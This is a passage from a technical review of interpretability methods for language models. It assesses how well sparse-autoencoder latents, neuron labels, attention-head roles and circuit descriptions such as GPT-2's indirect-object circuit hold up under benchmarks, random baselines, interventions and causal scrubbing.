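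An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. TopK recovered nearly all the known features and BatchTopK almost none, which is striking because the two differ mainly in whether the limit on active latents applies to each input or to a whole batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and gave them more of the structure that real features might have. Most features belong to trees, where a child appears only with its parent and siblings never appear together. Some features tend to occur together, and feature frequencies range from 40 per cent of inputs to 1 in 2,000. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models have more features than any dictionary has latents.

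Each latent was treated as a detector for the planted feature with the closest direction and scored by F1. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained on the correct answers for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Vague labels can't explain the shortfall, because the test used no verbal labels. Allowing more latents to fire at once reduced misses but increased false alarms.

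Making features vary more in strength improved the match between directions but lowered F1, because weak occurrences were hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. Matching pursuit, a design that selects latents one at a time, had the highest explained variance but poor F1. As the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its F1 fell. It seems to have become better at using accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activations.

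### How realistic are planted features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Autoencoders are designed on the assumption that features are fixed directions that add up, and the artificial data satisfies this assumption exactly. They argue that a design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real model.

That argument works only if the artificial data is no harder in other respects, and the first benchmark may well be harder. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36 by a rough calculation. The figure for the larger benchmark is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The near-total failure of three designs may therefore be partly due to the features being unusually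 close together.

The larger benchmark is a better guide because it reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models, including Matryoshka's good detection but poor reconstruction. But nobody knows how many features a real model has, how much they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go, so the similar results could have different causes. Both benchmarks also leave out features that are not single directions, such as the loop for curve orientation that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

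Another advantage of planted features is that they are known to be the correct ones, whereas "starts with S" is a category that people chose. The probe and the ablation test show that Gemma-2-2B has usable information about that category, but the model could organise spelling around slightly different ones. A low F1 on first letters may therefore reflect a poor choice of concept as well as poor recovery by the autoencoder, while the F1 of 0.88 on planted features measures recovery alone.

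### Comparing latents with random ones

A high score means little if a random unit would score as high. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators see patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) later found apparent features in untrained language models with random weights.

A model with random weights still produces different activations for different words. A latent that fires on "Wednesday" in such a model may accurately indicate that the word is in the input, but it isn't evidence that training taught the model anything about Wednesdays. A clear label alone therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

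Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activations. They tried three restrictions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
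- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide when latents fire stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the most relevant latent, or the five most relevant, can identify concepts such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

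| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, so the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But their summary compares the trained version with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. With three training runs per version, they found that the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing.

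The differences between the editing scores are also more significant than they look. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, a failed baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. The frozen decoder in the table retains only a quarter of the trained autoencoder's advantage over the roughly 0.5 expected from doing nothing.

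The soft-frozen decoder does retain all of it, but its directions aren't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align with a real feature far more closely than chance would predict, and its encoder is free to learn when the latent should fire. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but a latent doesn't need such a close match to be useful.

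The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, because a label describes when a latent fires. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 200 latents from each autoencoder, then use each label to distinguish 50 texts that activate the latent from 50 random texts that don't. Fully trained BatchTopK latents scored 0.90 on average and soft-frozen ones 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7, so trained latents are clearly easier to label than these random ones. Still, a researcher who searched a large dictionary with random firing patterns would find thousands of latents with plausible labels, including one for words about kindness and other positive traits.

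Defenders of autoencoders could reply that groups of latents capture a feature together, even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues respond that with five latents, the best baseline trails the trained version by only 3 to 8 per cent. But guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.50, and in the table the best baseline loses about 15 per cent of the trained version's advantage over guessing. Their other response is stronger, at least for anyone who names single latents. They argue that researchers label and change latents one at a time, so features that exist only in groups would undermine the names anyway.

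They present the study as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. That seems right, but it limits what they can conclude about TopK. They suggest that TopK succeeded with planted features only because the data was simple, since frozen versions did nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. But if these tests can't detect whether an autoencoder has found the real features, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

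### Different dictionaries, different units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) found that autoencoders of different sizes yield different latents. This is evidence against treating latents as the network's own parts, because two autoencoders trained on the same layer should then find the same ones. Bussmann and colleagues (2024) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", so whether "Einstein" is one unit or several depends on which autoencoder a researcher uses.

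Even dictionaries of the same size differ if training starts from different random values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30 per cent of latents recurred between two such runs on Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important latents were less likely to recur than others. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as recurring if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

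They trace this to a few activations that are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers they studied, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all variance lies along one direction. A single latent could represent that direction, but so could a group of latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK training does not favour any one of these solutions, so each run builds a different group. If one latent in the group is set to zero, the other components no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse. In four models, removing only the components outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage. A latent can therefore look very important without representing an important concept, which is a problem for researchers who select the parts of a circuit by the effect of setting each latent to zero.

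The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. Autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only 67 per cent of the variance outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Across whole dictionaries, the share stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so the correction solves the problem for the most important latents but leaves much of the general disagreement. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found, somewhat reassuringly, that the spaces spanned by groups of latents recur much more reliably than individual latents.

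In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the strength of activations also raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. But this kind of penalty also rewards absorption, so two runs could both produce a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Recurrence is good evidence that a latent is not an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the latent's name is right.

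## Whether changing a unit has the effect its label predicts

Even if a label predicts every time a unit fires, the network may not use the unit as the label suggests. Researchers test this by changing the unit's value and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. One of their examples uses the prompt "The year after Y is". If a neuron's "years" label is correct, replacing its value for 2023 with its value for 2000 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

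The tasks covered labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 80,000 labels, or 27 per cent of the total. For locations, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is". Labels about numbers were tested with more than one task, such as converting miles to kilometres and comparing two years, because two neurons with the same vague label might have different functions.

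The researchers also swapped many neurons at once. They ranked neurons by how confidently GPT-4's labels tied them to the concept, then swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they swapped groups of the same size chosen at random, and groups chosen by how well the neurons' activations separated the concept's words from other words in the test prompts.

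Groups of neurons chosen by label changed the output as predicted about as often as random groups did. The only exception was numbers, where groups chosen by label did better than random groups but far worse than groups chosen by activation. Swapping a single neuron did not have the predicted effect in any task tested. Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect, and the 20 per cent of those neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80 per cent of it.

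### One neuron among many

If many neurons contribute to the same function, we shouldn't expect swapping one of them to change the model's answer. Suppose 50 neurons contribute equally to the model's representation of the current year. With 2023 in the prompt, the model scores "2024" 5 points above "2001", and swapping all 50 neurons would exactly reverse this. Swapping one neuron then shifts the difference by 0.2, leaving "2024" ahead by 4.8, and the answer changes only after 26 are swapped. A test that counts only changed answers would give each neuron a score of zero when swapped alone, even though every neuron fits its label.

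Redundancy can also keep ablation from showing that a component matters. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two components are duplicates, their importance shows only if both are removed.

This explains why single neurons had no effect, but not why groups chosen by label did no better than random groups. The comparison somewhat favored choosing neurons by their activations, because that ranking used words from the test prompts. The swap also works only if a neuron's value shows which number is present, and a neuron can fit the label "numbers" without doing that. So the results are good evidence that GPT-4's labels are a poor guide to which neurons to change, but weaker evidence that the labeled neurons aren't involved.

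Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to gather a concept into one unit, so a single latent should have a clearer effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this in GPT-2 small with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Each of 16 names had a latent that fired strongly when that name was the answer and weakly when it was the repeated name. Ablating one of these latents had a small effect in the predicted direction. It lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 points, from about 3.7, and hardly affected prompts with other answers.

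With 15 of the latents ablated together, the model was still right on 98 per cent of prompts, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways. But each latent matters only for its own name. If the 15 mostly belong to different names, the ablation removes only about one relevant latent per prompt, so the result is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems.

When Munigety reworded the prompts, for example to "it was John who handed a drink to", the latents still fired at 80 to 90 per cent of their usual strength, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For the name "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A label can therefore correctly predict when a latent fires under both wordings but poorly predict its effect under one of them. This result comes from one small model, and Munigety trained the autoencoder only on the original wording, so labels from a dictionary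 trained on more varied wording might predict effects better.

### What a latent responds to and what it promotes

Most labels come from the inputs that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also wrote labels from a unit's effect on the output. One method uses the matrix $W_U$ with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token. Applying it to a latent's direction $v$ gives

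$$w = W_U \,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest entries in $w$ are the tokens that the latent would promote if it acted directly on the output. The other method sets the latent to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

The team then tested each label in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote sentences that should activate the latent and sentences that should not, and the label passed if the first group produced higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers steered the model by raising the latent's value while the model wrote. A judge saw these texts alongside two sets produced by steering random latents and had to pick the set that fit the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

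Labels based on inputs did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually beat either alone, even on the input test. For example, one latent fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

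Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. The labels were similar in 41 cases, and in 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. The sample includes only latents whose labels passed both tests, so it can't be used to estimate how often a label is wrong about a latent's effect.

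Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. They applied $W_U$ to each latent's direction and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they greatly increased the latent's value on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

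Here $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked listed token, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The score is near 1 if the change makes one of the listed tokens almost certain.

They scored 6,800 latents from two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while in the last third the pattern was reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

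A latent in layer 8 of the smaller model fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength doesn't make the model write about that concept, and at high strength the model repeats "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promotes "hair", and steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

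The first latent may fit a label like "the word *primary*", even though it looks like a failure. If it signals to later layers that the previous word was "primary", then "school" is a reasonable continuation. Some latents with high scores on both measures behave similarly. For example, steering with one that fires on "contact" makes the model write "lenses". So a label can be right about a latent's role and still mislead readers who expect steering to make the model write about the named concept.

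To test whether the output score helps in practice, Arad and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table gives results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, result published with the benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
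| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report that their filtered latents scored nearly three times as high as the published result. Compared with their own rerun, the scores rose by 86 per cent in layer 20 and 21 per cent in layer 31. Filtering also discards concepts whose latents don't steer well, so the gain comes from choosing easier concepts as well as better latents.

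Later work supports the conclusion that activations are a weak basis for choosing which latents to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks, and found that steering with the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour did not work best. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues for judging latents by their downstream effects.

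### Side effects of steering

A latent that has the effect its label predicts may also have other effects. *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social biases. Each latent was tested for its effects on 11 types of bias and on two measures of general ability. One latent, listed in the appendix, is labeled "gender bias awareness". This label predicts an effect on gender bias and implies little effect on other types of bias, so testing the latent on all 11 types checks both expectations.

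The study found a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which steering could change the model's biases without much loss of ability. But it also found off-target effects and cases where the texts that activated a latent did not predict what steering with it would do.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) varied the strength of steering and compared the results with steering along random directions. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions like "Are you sentient?" contained a disclaimer. Raising the latent reduced the share to 34 per cent, although the label predicts an increase, and the model instead wrote that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection".

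This result is weaker evidence against the label than it looks, because the push was about a third as large as the model's typical activations and most of the text was damaged. Only 12 of 96 answers avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, and a standard check for broken text flagged none of the repetitive answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the team got fluent text by lowering a similar latent. Disclaimers fell from 97 to 61 per cent, as the label predicts, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, which the label does not predict. The team screened 50 latents in Qwen and found no other coherent change of this kind.

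Some effects appear only when several latents change together. In Qwen, lowering the disclaimer latent or either of two others, whose labels concern philosophy and wonder, left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers lowered all three, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe or a list but filled it with codes like "Vc. 100+". Lowering each of five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in a total of 360 answers. Nothing in the three labels suggests an effect on recipes.

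Steering with random directions of comparable strength also reduced the variety of the model's wording by about a third. Some side effects therefore come from disturbing the network, whatever the direction, so a random direction of equal strength is a better baseline than no steering.

The effect of steering can also depend on whether the model has been fine-tuned. In tests with stereotypes, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

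### When the result of an intervention misleads

An intervention can fail for reasons unrelated to the label. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a latent's direction was almost opposite to that of the feature it represented. The experimenter's program raised the latent to turn the feature on, but this pushed the output into a region where the network sets it to zero. The measured effect was exactly 0, although the latent did affect the output.

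Misleading successes are harder to spot. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that swapping activations along a chosen direction can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. A small example shows how. A network receives a number $x$ and has three neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

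The output always equals $x$, and its value comes entirely from $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and although it would change if $h_2$ did, $h_2$ is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher thinks the network stores $x$ in the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The three neurons are (1, 0, 1) when $x$ is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when $x$ is 5. The researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the value along this direction with the value from the run on 5. The sum of the first two neurons has to rise from 1 to 5, so each rises by 2. The neurons are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

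The swap succeeds perfectly, although $h_3$ is still 1. The direction reads $x$ from a neuron that does not affect the output and passes it on through a neuron that is normally inactive. Swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not change the output. Latents can have this problem because their directions usually combine many neurons.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitively good explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The example shows that such illusions are possible, however common they are. One way to check for an illusion is to see whether the swap produces values that never otherwise occur, such as 2 for $h_2$. But a neuron that is inactive on the test prompts may be active on others, so this check can't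 always show whether a route is unused.

### Four tests of an attention head

Role labels for attention heads usually rest on several kinds of evidence together, and Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how much that combination establishes. Four tests address different questions:

- **Necessity:** does ablating the head harm the task?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets?
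- **Repair:** after ablation, does restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undo the damage?
- **Transfer:** does moving the head's output into another prompt make the model carry out the first prompt's computation?

The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, ablation identified a set of five heads that clearly mattered more for that type than for the others. The transfer test with all its controls covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations that involve computation.

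Clock times in Qwen look like a good case for a role label. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on clock-time prompts by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop for any other type of prompt was 0.486. The leading head is in the first layer. Restoring its output at the question positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions, so the head matters while the model is processing the question.

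Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt that asks for a time to be added and put it into a matching prompt that asks for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target and differed only in other ways, the answer's log-probability rose by 1.338. Answers that made no sense for either operation also became more likely. The head therefore seems to carry broad information about the prompt rather than the operation.

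Other heads also passed the repair test and failed the transfer test. The last column shows how much the log-probability of the source prompt's answer changed.

| Model and prompts | Layer of the head | Damage repaired | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

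A different problem arose with Qwen's leading arithmetic head, in layer 23. Restoring its output at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the question positions repaired almost none, so the head seems to support the answer rather than select an operation. Although it passed the first screen, "arithmetic head" would be the wrong name for it, because it is not specific to arithmetic. On a larger set of prompts, ablating it reduced exact answers by 9 percentage points for arithmetic and by 10 for the worst-affected control, which was mostly clock times.

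Moving a head's output into a subtraction prompt is a demanding test, however, because the prompt still specifies subtraction and every other head still processes that instruction. If several heads select the operation together, moving the output of only one may fail for the same reason that swapping one "years" neuron fails. The results are evidence against calling a head a self-contained "addition" switch, but not against saying that it helps the model process questions about time.

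Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state. In Qwen, adding a direction known to represent a task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unstated, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The positive result was clearer in a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, where adding a direction overrode the stated operation in 94 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. However, only one of three training runs had formed a suitable state, and the test changed the model's running activations rather than the output of a head.

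Nobody has therefore shown that the method would detect a head that carries an operation in a large model, so Quirke doesn't claim that such heads are absent. The prompts follow fixed templates, with only 25 of each type, and the head transfers lack complete error estimates. The study also leaves open whether groups of heads, or other parts of the network, carry an operation that no single head does.

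## Whether circuits do what their descriptions say

In a circuit description, each part has a named role and passes its result to the next. The description can be wrong even if every part matters to the task, because the parts may pass on something other than what their names suggest.

The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. Its task is the one Munigety used, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3 per cent of such prompts. On average, it scores the right name 3.56 higher than the other name, a gap called the logit difference.

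### From the repeated name to the answer

The proposed algorithm is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Of the model's 144 attention heads, 26 belong to the circuit, and the main ones work in this order:

1. **Duplicate-token heads** act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write down that the word has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, produce the same signal by another route.
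2. **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last word. They read this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from John.
3. **Name mover heads** also act at the last word. They attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

There are also two "negative name movers", which lower the score of names they attend to, and eight "backup name movers", which take over if the main ones are missing.

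Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They replaced the signal one head sends along one route with the signal it sends when the prompt contains three unrelated names, then measured how much the logit difference fell. This method, called path patching, shows which heads affect the answer and which later heads they act through.

### What supports each name

It took separate tests to show that a head does what its name describes, and the name movers passed the most convincing ones. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its score. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

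The S-inhibition heads are named for reducing the name movers' attention to the subject. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. "Inhibits the subject" is a fair summary on these prompts, but it leaves out that the position signal matters more.

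There is less evidence for the earlier heads. The duplicate-token heads do attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, but Wang and colleagues write that they ran out of time to check the weights to confirm that the heads copy a position. The induction heads pass the usual tests for continuing a repeated sequence, but they do a different job in this circuit, where they serve as pointers to the first "John", and nobody worked out how.

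"Backup name mover" is the loosest label, because it describes how the researchers selected these heads better than it describes what the heads normally do. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. They gave the name to the eight heads that then had the most direct influence on the answer. Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

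*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) independently supports three connections that Wang and colleagues claimed in GPT-2 small, such as S-inhibition heads affecting the name movers' queries. It traced contributions backwards through the model without changing any activations. The expected kind of head appeared in at least 95 per cent of the traces, with a median rank of third or better. But the trace also assigned large contributions to parts of the first layer on every prompt, even those without the task, so a large contribution is not always evidence of a role in the task.

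### Swapping the middle step

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, used interchange interventions to test whether the heads do the jobs attributed to them. If the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which name to avoid, then replacing that signal with one from another prompt should change the answer predictably. The table shows how often this prediction held in the unmodified GPT-2 small, in a circuit that an automatic search found in it, and in a "condensed" circuit. Senthil Kumar made the condensed circuit by removing connections in rounds and training a small add-on to the model after each round, so that what remained could still do the task.

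| What was swapped | Condensed circuit | Circuit found by search | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the name movers | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Signal from the S-inhibition heads | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Random connections, as a control for the second row | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The first row hardly separates the three because name movers write the answer, so replacing their output with their output from another prompt naturally produces that prompt's answer. The second row does test the algorithm, and the prediction fails for more than a third of the pairs in the model the description was written for.

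The S-inhibition heads clearly carry much of the signal, since random connections score almost nothing. The failures probably come from other routes that still carry the original signal, just as the prompt's instruction survived when Quirke moved the output of one head. The condensed circuit has fewer such routes. It contains 24 heads, 17 of which Wang and colleagues had named, whereas the circuit found by search needs 61 heads for similar accuracy, and 36 of those have no published role. Size may also affect the scores. When the searched circuit was cut to the same number of connections, it still worked in only one of three runs, where it scored 0.845 against 0.965. Extra training can therefore produce a model that fits the description better, which is useful but doesn't make the description more accurate for the original model.

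### Keeping only the circuit

Wang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, its best-known score, by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13 per cent of the original, so the circuit retains 87 per cent of the model's performance.

This figure needs two qualifications. The average still contains whatever is the same in all those prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. The test also leaves in place the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model can't do the task at all, and the description doesn't explain what they contribute.

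A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers misses the model's logit difference by only 0.1, so it looks at least as good. Yet it leaves out heads that the model relies on when others fail. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compares the resulting logit differences $F$:

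$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and either one is enough. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful. If that copy, $K$, is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, which shows that the circuit omitted the other copy.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. When they removed random sets or all heads of one type, the circuit and the model still behaved similarly. When they used a program to search for the worst set one step at a time, the gap between them reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads of several types, and nobody has explained them. On this hardest test, the detailed circuit did about as badly as the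 simple one.

So the circuit predicts how the model behaves when it is intact and after simple damage, but its predictions can be badly wrong after damage chosen to make them fail. If a circuit is small enough, every subset of it can be tested, and the result doesn't depend on which subsets are sampled. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 condensed circuits with up to 13 connections each, and found that 11 of them contained no smaller subset that still did the task. But these circuits are in retrained models. In ordinary networks, a comparably complete check is possible only for very small ones, by proof.

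### Scrambling what the account calls irrelevant

Faithfulness tests leave the heads inside the circuit alone. The score would be the same if every role label in it were wrong.

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing, which also tests the labels. An account of a circuit implies that certain inputs are interchangeable for a given part. If a duplicate-token head outputs only the position of the first "John", its output should be the same for any prompt with a repeated name in that position, whatever the name is. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations of all parts of the network at once, each with one from a randomly chosen input that is equivalent for that part under the account. This scrambles anything that is irrelevant under the account. If the account is right, the model performs as well as before.

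Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on single groups of heads. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had other names in the same positions. This caused less than 8 per cent of the loss caused by replacing the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing the position signal caused at least 88 per cent. The claim that these heads carry information about position rather than the name is therefore well supported, although the mechanism is unknown.

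The score in causal scrubbing is the share of performance that survives. With $L$ for the model's loss,

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the part of the model under study receives unrelated inputs. If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 4.0 with unrelated inputs and 3.5 after scrubbing, the account recovers 50 per cent.

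Chan and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Their first account was close to the standard one, in which the head matches a single earlier token and copies the one after it. On text where induction is likely to help, this account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance.

They then let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and counted more of the first layer's output at the current position as relevant. They also gave special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The refined account recovered 86 per cent.

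The description that most people have in mind when they say "induction head" is the one that scored low. It gets the main idea right but leaves out much of what makes the heads useful on real text. The refined description is more accurate but much harder to remember.

It is also easy to get a high score with a less specific account. If an account treats nothing as irrelevant, the test scrambles nothing and recovers 100 per cent of the performance, so a score means little unless readers also know how much the account rules out. Two mistakes in an account can also cancel each other and leave the performance unchanged.

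### How the errors of units combine

Earlier tests gave error rates for single units, and it is tempting to work out from them how reliable a whole circuit must be. An invented example shows why this depends on the wiring. Suppose every unit does its job correctly 90 per cent of the time, the units' errors are independent, and the circuit has three steps that must all succeed. The circuit is then right in

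$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

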